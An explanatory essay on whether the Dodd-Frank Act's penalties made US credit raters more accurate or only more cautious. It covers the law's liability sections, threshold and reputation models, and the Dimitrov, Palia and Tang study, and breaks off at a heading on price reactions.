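# Credit ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act: did the threat of penalties make raters more accurate or only more cautious, and would AI evaluators respond the same way?

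## What a credit rating is for, and what the 2010 law changed

A credit rating is a published opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts in full and on time. The firms that issue these opinions, such as Moody's, S&P and Fitch, are called credit rating agencies, or raters. In July 2010, after many highly rated mortgage securities had failed, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act, which made it easier to sue raters and to sanction them for inaccurate ratings. Economists disagree about the effect. Some find that raters became more accurate, or at least no less accurate, while others find that they became more cautious, giving borrowers lower ratings without judging them any better. The same question would arise for AI evaluators, who test AI systems and report whether they are dangerous, if they faced penalties for missing dangers.

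### The rating scale

S&P's scale runs from AAA down to D, the grade for a borrower that has defaulted, or failed to pay what it owes. S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) defines AAA as an extremely strong capacity to meet financial commitments and BBB as an adequate one. A borrower graded B can pay now but is vulnerable if business or economic conditions turn bad. Plus and minus signs subdivide the grades from AA to CCC. Moody's uses slightly different letters, and its Baa3 corresponds to S&P's BBB-.

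The most important line on the scale falls between BBB- and BB+. Investors and regulators call ratings of BBB- and above investment grade, and ratings of BB+ and below speculative grade. Many institutional investors set minimum ratings in their guidelines, so a one-step downgrade across this line can prevent some of them from buying a bond.

Credit ratings rank borrowers by risk but do not give a probability of default. The ranking has been reliable, according to the raters' own figures. S&P Global Ratings reports three-year default rates of 0.91% for companies rated BBB, 4.17% for BB, 12.41% for B, and 45.67% for the lowest grades, CCC and CC.

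Pension funds, insurers, mutual funds and banks use ratings to compare bonds and to limit the risk they take on. Investment bankers use them to help set the price of a new bond, and companies use them to check whether a trading partner is likely to honour a contract. The borrower usually pays for its own rating, which, as the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* warns, may tempt the rater to grade it too kindly. (The SEC is the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of American securities markets.)

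### Missed defaults, false warnings and informativeness

A missed default, known in the rating studies as a type I error, occurs when a borrower that a rater called safe later defaults. Silicon Valley Bank is a recent case. According to S&P Global Ratings, the bank and its parent company were both rated in the BBB category at the start of 2023, and both defaulted within the year. Every other American company that had an S&P rating at the start of that year and defaulted during it already had a speculative grade.

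A false warning, or type II error, occurs when a rater calls a borrower risky and the borrower does not default within a set period. For example, a company might hold a BB rating in January and then make every debt payment due through the following January. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, by Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, is the best-known study of the Act's effects. It sets the period at one year and counts as a false warning every bond issue rated BB+ or lower that does not default in that time.

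The term "false warning" makes the result sound worse than it is. S&P Global Ratings puts the worldwide default rate of speculative-grade companies at 3.7% in 2023 and 1.9% in 2022, so more than 96% of them would have counted as false warnings in both years. But a BB rating was never a forecast of default within twelve months. Even a rater who knew every borrower's exact odds of default would give thousands of false warnings. The number would rise if more companies became risky but survived, or if raters graded the same companies more harshly. To tell whether a rise in false warnings reflects worse judgement, we therefore also need evidence of how risky the borrowers were.

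Informativeness is how much investors learn from a rating change. Economists usually measure it by how much the price moves around the announcement. If a bond falls from $100 to $99 in the days around a downgrade, investors evidently learned something from it, or at least acted as if they had. If the price stays at $100, they either knew already or gave the rater's opinion no weight. So a rating change can be accurate but uninformative, for instance when it comes a month after the bad news.

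### Why Congress blamed the raters

The failures of 2007 and 2008 began in structured finance, not ordinary corporate bonds. In structured finance, a bank pools loans such as home mortgages and sells investors separate securities backed by the borrowers' payments. Raters had given many of these securities their highest grades, and the securities then defaulted in large numbers. In S&P Global's long-run figures, 0.34% of corporate borrowers rated AAA defaulted within five years, compared with 3.49% of structured securities with the same grade, about ten times the rate.

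In Section 931 of the Act, Congress found that inaccurate ratings of structured products had "contributed significantly to the mismanagement of risks" by financial institutions and investors. It also found that raters do commercial work, like other financial gatekeepers, and should face the same standards of liability and oversight as auditors, securities analysts and investment bankers. Martha Coakley, then attorney general of Massachusetts, quoted these findings in her office's *Rating Agency Consents and Regulation AB* (2011), a letter to the SEC.

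Congress complained about ratings of structured finance products, but it raised the penalties for ratings of every kind, including the corporate bond ratings that Dimitrov and colleagues later used to test the Act's effects. They caution that their findings may not apply to structured products, because that market changed so much after 2008 for other reasons.

### Section 933: what a plaintiff must plead

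Before the Act, raters argued in court that a rating is an opinion, which the First Amendment protects as free speech. Dimitrov and colleagues explain that to overcome this defence, a plaintiff had to show that the rater knew the rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy, and that most suits ended before trial. Law Journal Newsletters' *Civil Liability of Rating Agencies* (2010) describes fraud claims that nevertheless survived a motion to dismiss, including one by Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, in which the plaintiffs could point to facts suggesting that the rater knew of, or recklessly ignored, evidence against its rating.

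Section 933 shifted the focus of private securities fraud suits from what the rater believed to how it did its work. A plaintiff may now plead that the rater knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation of the security or to obtain reasonable verification of the facts from third parties. An investor without proof that analysts doubted their own AAA rating may still be able to show that nobody checked the underlying loans.

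The provision concerns pleading, the stage at which a judge decides whether a case may go forward, although Dimitrov and colleagues write of what plaintiffs must now "prove". A plaintiff who gets past this stage gains access to the rater's internal documents, and they expected more suits to get that far and bring damaging material to light. The plaintiff must still allege recklessness or worse, which is a fairly high standard. A rater who investigated honestly but carelessly is not liable on this ground.

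Federal securities law contains a safe harbour that shields many forward-looking statements, such as a company's profit forecasts, from liability when they turn out wrong. Ratings are also forecasts, but Section 933 removed this defence for them. It also applied to raters the enforcement and penalty provisions that govern statements by registered accounting firms and securities analysts, which made it easier for the SEC itself to bring a case.

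### Section 932: supervision and the loss of registration

Section 932 concerns the SEC's powers over raters registered with it, which the law calls "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". The U.S. Code lists Section 932 and part of Section 933 as amendments to the passage of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 that governs these raters. Under Section 932, the SEC examines each registered rater every year, and raters must report on their internal controls, explain their methods and publish figures on how their past ratings performed.

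The heaviest sanction is the loss of registration. A rater registers separately for up to five classes of rating: financial institutions, insurance companies, corporate issuers, asset-backed securities and government securities. Before 2010, the SEC could revoke a registration if it judged that the rater lacked adequate resources. According to Dimitrov and colleagues, it can now also suspend or revoke registration for a single class if the ratings in that class prove inaccurate, so a rater could lose its corporate bond business and keep the rest.

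How the SEC would establish inaccuracy is less clear. By law it may not regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, and it acknowledges in its bulletin for investors that there is no agreed way to measure accuracy. The SEC would easily notice a wave of defaults among highly rated bonds, but it would find it much harder to show that a long run of ratings had been one step too low. Dimitrov and colleagues also note that people rarely accuse raters of excessive caution.

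### Section 939G and the freeze of July 2010

The strictest liability in the Act came from the repeal of an SEC rule. A company that offers securities to the public must first file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus for investors. If the statement relies on an expert, such as an accountant or an engineer, the expert must consent in writing to being named. An expert who consents accepts liability under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 for errors in the part they contributed. Rule 436(g) exempted registered raters from both the consent requirement and this liability from 1982 until Section 939G of the Dodd-Frank Act repealed it.

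Section 11 is much harsher than Section 933 because it requires the expert to show that he or she took due care, instead of requiring the investor to show that the expert was at fault. The SEC (2009) had already asked for comments on dropping the exemption. Laurence Tribe and Thomas Goldstein, writing as consultants to Moody's, objected that raters would face "crushing" liability and might be unable to issue ratings at all. Large investors, including the California public employees' pension fund, supported the change. Coakley reviewed these comments in her letter and thought the alarm was overdone. According to a standard treatise on securities regulation that she cited, Section 11 had produced no substantial recovery in its first 30 years.

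As they had said they would, the raters refused to consent to the use of their ratings in registration statements. Moody's announced its refusal on 15 July 2010, S&P on 16 July and the smaller rater DBRS on 20 July. According to American Banker's *Ford Motor Credit in $1B Bond Sale*, raters forbade clients to print ratings in such documents, citing an unknown added liability if the issuer defaulted.

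For asset-backed securities, this created a deadlock. The SEC's Regulation AB requires the prospectus to disclose any rating on which the sale depends, and these sales generally depended on one. Issuers could not leave the rating out without breaking Regulation AB, and they could not include it without a consent that nobody would give. Public offerings stopped on 22 July, the day the repeal took effect. Ford's finance arm was in the middle of selling $1.08 billion of securities backed by car loans. Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* reports that the sale was reportedly pulled on Wednesday and went ahead after the SEC stepped in late on Thursday.

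The freeze was therefore real but very short, and it hit a market that the crisis had already shrunk. Meredith Cross, who ran the SEC division that reviews registration statements, said in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* (2010) that few issuers were active in it. On 22 July she announced that issuers could omit ratings for six months. In a letter to Ford dated 23 November, the SEC's *Response of the Office of Chief Counsel* (2010), her staff noted that the raters still refused their consent and that registered offerings could not take place without relief. The staff extended the permission to omit ratings "pending further notice".

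Dimitrov and colleagues describe this as a suspension of Section 939G for structured products, which is true in effect but not in law. Rule 436(g) remains abolished. The SEC staff promised only not to recommend enforcement against issuers that omit the ratings Regulation AB requires. As the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office pointed out, such a promise doesn't change the law or bind the commissioners.

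The provisional arrangement has lasted. Americans for Financial Reform (2022), a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, and nine other signatories asked the SEC to reverse it more than eleven years after the letter. The SEC's page for the letter shows no notice of withdrawal. When the SEC (2025) invited comments on revising Regulation AB, it asked about data on individual mortgages and about definitions. According to Mondaq's *ABS Market Update* (2026), a September 2026 change that lets issuers submit drafts for confidential review did not change the disclosure duties under Regulation AB.

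Corporate bonds avoided the deadlock because no rule requires their issuers to print a rating in the prospectus. Cross expected no meaningful effect on that market, but Dimitrov and colleagues treat the raters' refusal as a loss of information to buyers of new corporate bonds. That loss looks small, because buyers could still find the rating without the rater being liable for it as an expert. Cooley's *New SEC CDIs Regarding Consents of Credit Rating Agencies*, a law firm's summary of the SEC staff's guidance, lists places where an issuer may still give its rating without the rater's consent, including term sheets and press releases.

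Section 11 liability therefore barely affected either market. The raters avoided the harshest penalty in the Act by keeping their ratings out of the one document where it applied, which didn't require them to rate more carefully or give lower ratings. Any change in how they graded companies after 2010 must have come mainly from Sections 932 and 933.

### What took effect in July 2010 and what came later

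President Obama signed the Act on 21 July 2010, and under the U.S. Code it took effect one day later, except where Congress provided otherwise. Many provisions could not operate until the SEC wrote detailed rules. Two of these provisions also bear on raters' incentives. Section 939A required federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their regulations, though Bradshaw argues that regulators continued to rely substantially on ratings. Section 939B ended the raters' exemption from the fair-disclosure rule, which limits companies' ability to give important information to selected outsiders before the public has it.

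The table follows the summary by Dimitrov and colleagues, which describes the position in April 2014.

| Section | In force from July 2010 | Came later |
|---|---|---|
| 932 | Power to suspend registration for one class of securities; yearly SEC reviews; requirements for raters' boards | Office of Credit Ratings, June 2012. Rules on internal controls, on separating sales from rating work and on fuller disclosure of ratings and methods: proposed May 2011, not final by April 2014 |
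| 933 | New pleading standard; end of the safe harbour; same penalty provisions as for accountants and analysts | Nothing |
| 939A | Nothing | SEC rules, September 2011; rules of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, January 2013 |
| 939B | Nothing | October 2010 |
| 939G | Repeal of Rule 436(g), with staff relief for asset-backed securities almost at once | Nothing |

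Dimitrov and colleagues chose July 2010 as their dividing date because the new exposure to lawsuits and SEC sanctions began then, while most of the rules meant to improve raters' internal procedures did not yet exist. Comparing ratings before and after that date therefore mostly captures the effect of the threat of punishment, without much of the compulsory improvement that Congress had planned alongside it. The separation is imperfect because their sample runs to May 2012, so their "after Dodd-Frank" period also includes the end of the fair-disclosure exemption and the first removals of ratings from federal rules. Raters also knew from May 2011 what rules the SEC was proposing, and could have begun to adapt before any of them became final.

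## How a one-sided penalty can lower ratings without improving them

A rater can miss fewer defaults by getting better at telling risky borrowers from safe ones. It can also assess borrowers exactly as before but warn about more of them, which takes no extra analysts or better data. A penalty for missed defaults rewards both responses, because both reduce missed defaults.

### Threshold and discrimination

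Suppose a rater assesses 1,000 borrowers, 50 of whom will default within the year. It gives each borrower a risk score and issues a warning, such as a speculative grade, when the score exceeds a threshold. The scores of the 950 sound borrowers are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The defaulters' scores are also normally distributed, with the same standard deviation but a mean of 1.5. Defaulters tend to score higher, but the two distributions overlap, so the rater will make mistakes wherever it sets the threshold.

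With the threshold at 1.5, the rater catches 25 defaulters and misses 25, because 1.5 is the middle of the defaulters' scores. About 6.7% of the sound borrowers also score above 1.5, which produces about 63 false warnings. If the rater lowers the threshold to 0.5, it catches 42 defaulters but gives about 293 false warnings. It knows no more about any borrower than before, and it gives 13 or 14 more false warnings for each extra defaulter it catches.

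Now suppose the rater leaves the threshold at 1.5 and improves its scores, perhaps by checking borrowers' accounts more closely, so that the defaulters' mean score rises to 2.5. It again catches 42 defaulters but gives only the original 63 false warnings, so its discrimination has improved.

| Rater | Defaulters caught, of 50 | False warnings, of 950 | Default rate among borrowers warned about | Default rate among the rest |
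|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, threshold 1.5 | 25 | 63 | 28% | 2.7% |
| Original scores, threshold 0.5 | 42 | 293 | 13% | 1.2% |
| Better scores, threshold 1.5 | 42 | 63 | 40% | 0.9% |

Statisticians show the difference with a graph called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The horizontal axis shows the share of sound borrowers who receive a warning, and the vertical axis shows the share of defaulters who do. Each threshold gives one point. With the original scores, a threshold of 1.5 flags 6.7% of sound borrowers and 50% of defaulters, and a threshold of 0.5 flags 31% and 84%. Both points lie on the same curve, which runs from the bottom left corner, where the rater warns about nobody, to the top right, where it warns about everybody. The better scores give a point at 6.7% and 84%, which lies on a higher curve.

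The area under the curve measures discrimination without using a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen sound borrower, which is about 86% for the original scores and 96% for the better ones. A rater who guessed would get 50%.

The cautious rater and the skilful rater both catch 42 defaulters, so they would look equally good in a study that counts only missed defaults. Counting only false warnings would make the cautious rater look bad and leave out the 17 extra defaulters it caught. We need both counts to tell whether a rater moved along its curve or reached a higher one.

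### The threshold that costs the rater least

Where a rater puts its threshold depends on what each mistake costs it. Let F be the cost to the rater of a false warning and M the cost of a missed default. If a borrower will default with probability p, a warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only if the borrower survives. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × M. The rater should warn when silence costs more:

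p × M > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

If F is 1 and M is 10, the rater should warn about any borrower whose probability of default exceeds 1/11, or 9.1%. If M rises to 50, the cut-off falls to 1/51, or 2.0%.

For the 1,000 borrowers with the original scores, that change moves the best threshold from about 1.2 to 0.1. The rater then catches 46 defaulters, up from 31, but its false warnings rise from about 113 to 435, nearly half of the sound borrowers. Issuing these extra warnings is the right choice from the rater's own point of view.

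For a rating agency, F includes the fees it loses when borrowers switch to a more generous competitor. M includes lawsuits, sanctions and public disgrace. The Dodd-Frank Act raised M but did not change F.

A lower threshold can be an improvement. False warnings (F) and missed defaults (M) also harm investors and the wider economy, and if a missed default does them fifty times as much harm as a false warning, a rater that acts as if the ratio were ten is too lenient. Many people thought in 2010 that raters had been far too lenient, at least with mortgage securities. If they were right, a penalty that makes raters more cautious corrects that fault, even if the raters learn nothing new about borrowers. The penalty does harm when it pushes the rater's ratio above society's.

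### Why each warning then moves prices less

Investors who know that a rater has become more cautious should react less to its warnings. Ignoring interest, if a bond from one of the 1,000 borrowers pays $100 in a year, or $40 if the borrower defaults, it is worth $97 before any rating appears, because it has a 5% chance of losing $60. At a threshold of 1.5, 28% of the borrowers the rater warns about will default, so a warning cuts the price by about $14. At the more cautious threshold of 0.5, only 13% will default, so a warning cuts the price by less than $5.

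A clean report is also worth more when it comes from a rater that warns more readily. If a borrower escapes a warning, its bond rises by about $1.35 under the high threshold and $2.30 under the low one. Both reactions are stronger if the rater gets better at telling weak borrowers from sound ones, with the bond falling by about $21 after a warning and rising by about $2.50 without one.

These calculations assume that investors have noticed the change in the rater's threshold. A rater does not announce its threshold, so investors must infer it from the ratings they see. If they are slow to do so, they will at first overreact to the extra downgrades, and their reaction will weaken only later.

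### Morris's honest adviser

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, used a mathematical model to show that an expert may distort her advice even when nobody can fine or sue her. In the example behind the title, a social scientist who is not racist has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism, but she knows that racists also oppose it. If she fears that the policy maker will think she is racist and ignore her in future, she may recommend affirmative action against her own judgement.

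The model has an adviser and a decision maker who deal with each other twice. In one of several settings Morris suggests, which is close to credit ratings, an investor is deciding how much to put into a risky asset, and a financial adviser knows something about its prospects. In each period the asset is equally likely to do well or badly. The adviser receives a private signal that is correct with probability γ, which is more than a half but less than one, and she tells the investor that the prospects are good or bad. He decides how much to invest, both see how the asset performs, and he revises his opinion of her. They then repeat these steps with a new asset.

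The investor does not know whether his adviser is honest or biased. An honest adviser, like the investor, wants the investment to fit the outcome as closely as possible. A biased adviser always wants him to invest more, perhaps because she has surplus stock to sell. The adviser's reputation, λ, is the probability the investor assigns to her being honest. He cannot pay her for accuracy, and she faces no direct penalty for lying.

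Morris works backwards from the second period, which is the last, so the adviser no longer needs to protect her reputation. An honest adviser then reports her signal truthfully, and a biased one always gives a good report. The investor allows for this when he updates his estimate of the asset's chances. If signals are right three times out of four and the adviser's reputation is 50%, a good report raises his estimate from 50% to only 58%. If her reputation is 90%, it raises the estimate to 70%. An honest adviser therefore has reason to value her reputation, even if she doesn't care about pride or pay, because it determines whether the investor will listen to her.

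In the first period, therefore, she has to consider how her advice will make her look. The biased adviser must be giving good reports more often than the honest one, since otherwise a good report would do her reputation no harm and she would always give one. It follows that every good report is evidence of bias. If honest advisers tell the truth, and biased ones give a good report with probability ν after a bad signal and always after a good one, an adviser who gives a good report and turns out to be right will have a new reputation of

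λγ / (λγ + (1 − λ)[γ + (1 − γ)ν]).

This is lower than λ whenever ν is above zero. Suppose an adviser has a reputation of 50% and signals that are right three times out of four. Suppose also that a biased adviser cares equally about the two periods, so she always gives good reports. A good report then cuts the adviser's reputation to 20% if it proves wrong, and to 43% even if it proves right. A bad report raises it to 100% whatever happens to the asset, because only honest advisers give bad reports.

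When an honest adviser gets a bad signal, telling the truth both helps the investor and makes her look good. After a good signal, telling the truth helps the investor with the current decision but reduces her influence over the next one. She will still tell the truth if the current decision matters enough. With the numbers above, Morris's formulas imply that honest advisers can keep telling the truth unless the second decision matters about twelve times as much as the first, so a moderate concern for reputation need not distort their advice.

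Morris proves that once the second decision is sufficiently more important than the first, advice in the first period carries no information. As honest advisers worry more about their reputation, they give bad reports more often, even after good signals. Good reports then come mostly from biased advisers, so giving one hurts an adviser's reputation more and influences the investor less. Biased advisers gain little from good reports and start giving bad ones too. Eventually both types give the same reports, and the investor ignores them. Morris also shows by example that this can happen when the game repeats forever, even if honest advisers are extremely patient and biased ones extremely impatient.

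Dimitrov and colleagues summarise the model by this extreme case, in which the expert gives the safe answer whatever she knows. Morris's own account is more balanced. Because they care about their reputation, biased advisers sometimes report bad signals truthfully in order to look honest (the "discipline effect"). Concern for reputation also helps the investor learn which sort of adviser he has (the "sorting effect"), but it does damage when it leads honest advisers to shade their reports (the "political correctness effect"). Any of the three effects may dominate. If honest advisers still tell the truth, concern for reputation can only help the investor.

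In credit ratings, the biased adviser can be read as a rater that favours the borrowers who pay it. Such a rater looks bought when it rates favourably and independent when it rates harshly. If most raters had been inflating their ratings before 2010, greater concern for reputation could have made ratings more informative by curbing that inflation. The pessimistic reading of Morris applies to raters that were already honest and had very large future business at stake.

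Several of the model's assumptions fit raters well. Critics nearly always suspect raters of being too generous. Morris shows that if investors worried equally about excessive harshness, honest advisers could tell the truth again, at least when there are only two possible signals. A rating is also a judgement that outsiders cannot easily check. If raters could prove afterwards what they had known, concern for their reputation would keep them honest.

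However, the model leaves out lawsuits and fines, both of which the Dodd-Frank Act added. Dimitrov and colleagues apply the model to the Act by arguing that it makes investors and officials more likely to see a favourable rating as biased. That is plausible, but a rater that feared only the fines and did not care about its reputation would also lower its ratings. Concern for reputation also does not always favour the safe answer. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, find that in some circumstances unbiased experts deliberately take the unpopular side to protect their reputation.

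Morris also points out that shading is harmless if listeners can undo it. If a rater lowered every rating by one step and investors knew, a BBB bond would simply become a BBB- bond, and its price would have no reason to change. Downgrades would move prices less while the rater was relabelling its borrowers, because many of them would contain no news, and the reaction would recover once it had finished. A lasting loss of information requires the rater to give the same grade to borrowers it would once have distinguished. (Even a harmless relabelling would matter to a company that lost its investment grade.)

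### Liability can raise effort and caution together

Dimitrov and colleagues, drawing on the economists Goel and Thakor (2011), point out that the law penalizes raters for ratings that prove too optimistic but not for ratings that prove too pessimistic. A rater can expect trouble if it gave an investment grade to a company that then defaulted, but neither investors nor the SEC is likely to complain if it gave a speculative grade to a company that survived.

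Such a penalty can also give the rater a reason to improve its judgement. When M is 10, the rater in the example loses about 300 from 113 false warnings and nearly 19 missed defaults. With the better scores and a threshold to match, it would lose about 143, so better judgement is worth about 157. When M is 50, it loses 639 with the original scores and 311 with the better ones, so better judgement is worth 328. If the extra work costs 250, the rater will do it when M is 50 but not when M is 10.

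It will also become more cautious. If a rater that catches 31 defaulters and gives 113 false warnings both improves its scores and resets its threshold, it will catch 47 defaulters and give about 184 false warnings. False warnings can therefore rise by more than 60% even when a rater's judgement has greatly improved. Its warnings are still almost as reliable, since about 20% of them come true, compared with 22% before. If it had only lowered the threshold, fewer than 10% would have come true.

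### Rules that refer to ratings

Ratings can also fall for a reason unrelated to punishment. In *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, Opp, Opp and Harris emphasise that ratings inform investors, but regulators also use them to decide what institutions may hold. If a bank can hold less capital against a highly rated bond, it will want the bond to have a high rating even if it learns nothing from the rating. In their model, rules that favour highly rated securities always increase the volume of such securities, but may make ratings either more or less informative.

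If such rules raise ratings, removing them should lower ratings. Jones, Alsakka and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating rating agencies*, read the model as predicting a general downward shift after the Dodd-Frank Act, because the Act reduced the regulatory advantages of a high rating. The shift would then be due to Section 939A, which told federal agencies to stop relying on ratings, and not to the new penalties. Timing helps to separate the two explanations. The first SEC rules under Section 939A took effect only in September 2011, so that section could explain a fall in ratings straight after July 2010 only if raters had acted in anticipation of the rules.

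### What the three hypotheses predict

Economists group these ideas into three hypotheses about how raters respond to tougher rules. Dimitrov and colleagues contrasted the disciplining hypothesis with the reputation hypothesis. Jones and colleagues, who studied European regulation, treated fear of punishment as a separate hypothesis, the conservatism hypothesis.

Under the disciplining hypothesis, penalties make ratings more accurate by leading raters to investigate more thoroughly, improve their methods and supervise their analysts. Under the conservatism hypothesis, raters lower their ratings to avoid fines, lawsuits and scrutiny. Jones and colleagues expect this effect to be strongest where a borrower's condition is hard to judge, as with banks. Under the reputation hypothesis, raters lower their ratings to protect or rebuild their reputations, especially where they have the most future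 business to lose.

| | Disciplining | Conservatism | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating levels | Lower where ratings had been too generous | Lower, most of all for borrowers that are hard to judge | Lower, most of all where reputation is worth most |
| False warnings | Fewer | More | More |
| Downgrades | Move prices more | Move prices less | Move prices less |
| Upgrades | Move prices more | Move prices more | No firm prediction |

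The entry for upgrades under conservatism rests on an argument by Jones and colleagues that a rater afraid of being too generous will check more carefully that each upgrade is justified. The example of the 1,000 borrowers gives the same result even if the rater takes no extra care, because the absence of a warning is more informative when the threshold for warning is low. Morris's model gives no clear answer for upgrades under reputation, because honest raters hold back some deserved upgrades while biased raters hold back some undeserved ones, so investors' trust in the remaining upgrades could rise or fall.

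A fall in average ratings is the weakest evidence of the four because it is consistent with all three hypotheses and with the removal of ratings from federal rules. Ratings had also been falling for decades. Jones and colleagues cite Baghai and colleagues (2014), who found that average ratings dropped by three steps between 1985 and 2009 while default rates declined. Any study of the Act has to show that ratings fell further than this trend and borrowers' financial condition would explain.

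More informative upgrades cannot separate disciplining from conservatism, since both predict them. False warnings and downgrades can separate them only if raters improve their judgement without moving their thresholds, as the disciplining column assumes. In that case, disciplining predicts the opposite of the other two explanations. But penalties that raise both effort and caution can produce more false warnings and slightly less informative downgrades, as in the example, even while raters get better at telling risky borrowers from safe ones. A rise in false warnings therefore shows that raters became more cautious or that borrowers changed, but not whether raters also became better judges. Testing that requires comparing missed defaults as well.

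Conservatism and reputation are even harder to tell apart, because both predict the same changes in ratings, false warnings and downgrades. Dimitrov and colleagues look for the effect of reputation by comparing industries. They argue that where Fitch has a small market share, Moody's and S&P earn more from their reputations and will protect them more carefully. But they also say that legal and regulatory penalties cost the two firms more in those industries, because they have more future income to lose. A rater that feared only penalties would therefore also react most strongly there.

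The change began in July 2010, which points more towards the law than towards damage to raters' reputations. If such damage made raters stricter, they should have become stricter in 2007 and 2008, before the Act, when the damage was heaviest. But it may not make them stricter at all. According to Jones and colleagues, Baghai and Becker (2020) find that raters with damaged reputations can win back market share by giving optimistic ratings, presumably because the borrowers who choose them like high grades.

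### When a penalty should buy effort

A penalty is most likely to improve a rater's judgement when the extra work this requires is not too expensive. In the example, raising M from 10 to 50 makes the extra work worth doing if it costs between about 157 and 328. If it costs less than 157, it was already worth doing, and if it costs more than 328, the rater will only lower its threshold. A rater that already uses all the useful information about a large public company may have little left to improve, but one that has never checked the loans behind a mortgage security can improve a great deal.

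The penalty should also depend on the rater's work, not only on the result. In *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013) make the quality of a rating depend on effort that other people cannot observe, which makes the right incentive hard to design. Section 933 of the Act partly solves this problem by tying private suits to how the rater investigated, so a rater with good records can defend a favourable rating that turned out badly. Caution also protects the rater, because investors sue over ratings that lost them money and rarely over low ones. A rater's registration can also be suspended for inaccurate ratings, and that penalty depends less on the rater's effort.

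Penalties on both kinds of mistake would remove the bias towards caution. Suppose the law raised F to about 2.1 and M to about 21, instead of raising M alone to 50. The original rater's mistakes would again cost it 639 in all, and better judgement would be worth about 335, almost the same as under the one-sided penalty. But the ratio of M to F would still be ten, so the rater would have no reason to move its threshold. It is harder to prove that ratings were too harsh, because a regulator would have to compare grades with default rates over many borrowers and several years. Such monitoring may help. Jones and colleagues cite Hirth (2014) for the finding that raters can become more honest when a regulator, rather than investors, checks their performance.

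Recessions also cause a problem, because many borrowers whom raters had judged sensibly default at once. A rater that expects punishment for these defaults can protect itself only by rating everyone lower in advance. Pacces and Romano (2014) propose a form of strict liability that is adjusted to protect raters from this kind of systemic risk. Raters would pay for mistakes without proof of fault, but damages would be capped. Raters could also choose how much liability to accept for each prediction, including none, unless regulators use the rating. Pacces and Romano argue that raters would then have reason to make their ratings as accurate as forecasting methods allow.

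## The main study: US corporate ratings from 2006 to 2012

Dimitrov and colleagues compared ratings of American corporate bonds before and after 21 July 2010, using data from January 2006 to May 2012. They concluded that ratings became lower, less accurate and less informative after the Act, as the reputation hypothesis predicts. The earlier period includes the financial crisis and the later one the recovery, so their conclusion depends heavily on whether their models can separate the effect of the law from the effect of the economy.

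### The sample and the raw figures

The sample consists of 26,625 announcements by Moody's, S&P or Fitch, including upgrades, downgrades, first ratings and reaffirmations. Of these, 18,606 came before the dividing date and 8,019 after it. The authors started the sample in 2006 so that the market would have finished adjusting to an earlier law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which had also changed how raters behaved.

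The sample excludes banks and other financial companies, foreign issuers, privately placed bonds and bonds already in default. It also excludes bonds rated only by Moody's, which has no grade for default, so its ratings would not show whether a bond had defaulted. A company with many bonds can appear in the sample many times, so the study treats announcements about the same company as related when calculating how precise its estimates are.

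The study numbers the grades from 1 for AAA to 21 for C, so a higher number means a worse rating. Both raw figures moved in the opposite direction to the study's conclusion. The average rating improved from 10.85 (about BB+) before the Act to 10.13 (about BBB-) after it, and false warnings fell from 44.8% of announcements to 39.2%.

The companies had become healthier in the meantime. Their average operating margin rose from 17.1% to 21.7%, their earnings covered their interest payments more comfortably, and their share prices became much steadier. The study found that ratings improved less than these changes would have justified by the standards of 2006 to 2010. This finding compares companies with the same measured financial health, so it depends on which measures the study used and how it used them.

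### Rating levels

To compare similar companies, Dimitrov and colleagues used an ordered logit, a statistical model for outcomes that fall into ranked categories. It gives each company a risk score, a weighted sum of its financial figures, and sets 20 boundaries between scores to separate the 21 grades. Because the score predicts a rating imperfectly, the model turns it into a probability for each grade. A computer finds the weights and boundaries that best fit the companies' actual ratings.

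The score uses the company's operating margin, interest coverage, long-term debt, total debt and stock market value. It also uses two measures taken from share prices: beta, which is how strongly the shares move with the market, and idiosyncratic volatility, which is how much they move for reasons specific to the company. The model allows for differences between the three raters and adds a constant to the score of every company rated after the Act. If that constant is positive, raters gave worse grades after July 2010 to companies with the same figures.

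The estimated constant is 0.171. Raising e to that power gives an odds ratio of 1.19, which means that the odds of a speculative grade were 1.19 times as high after the Act as before, holding the other variables fixed. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. For a company with a 50% chance of a speculative grade before the Act, the chance would rise to about 54%, and for a company with a 10% chance, it would rise to just under 12%.

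This effect is modest and only just statistically significant. The study reports a z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 2.14. That implies a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio from about 1.01 to 1.39, so the data are compatible with almost no change. Lower ratings would also fit the disciplining hypothesis, as the study acknowledges.

### False warnings

The model for false warnings is an ordinary logit, which works the same way but has only two outcomes, 1 for a false warning and 0 otherwise. Its financial measures are somewhat different and include return on assets, the ratio of debt to equity, the years until the bond matures and the past year's return on 30-year Treasury bonds.

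The odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high after the Act, which corresponds to an increase of 14.3 percentage points for a bond with average characteristics. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.4 to 2.4, so chance is a much less likely explanation here than for rating levels. The result also holds when requiring two years without a default instead of one, or when counting only bonds rated B+ or lower.

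Without the controls, the odds of a false warning fell by about a fifth. The choice of controls may also help explain why the odds ratio is 1.84 for false warnings but only 1.19 for rating levels. Few speculative-grade bonds default within a year, so the two models measure almost the same thing. But they use different controls, and the rating-level model also assumes that the Act had the same effect at every boundary on the scale, from AAA downwards.

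No bond in the sample defaulted within a year of receiving an investment-grade rating. With no missed defaults to count, the study could not test whether raters had caught more defaulters in exchange for the extra false warnings.

### Price reactions

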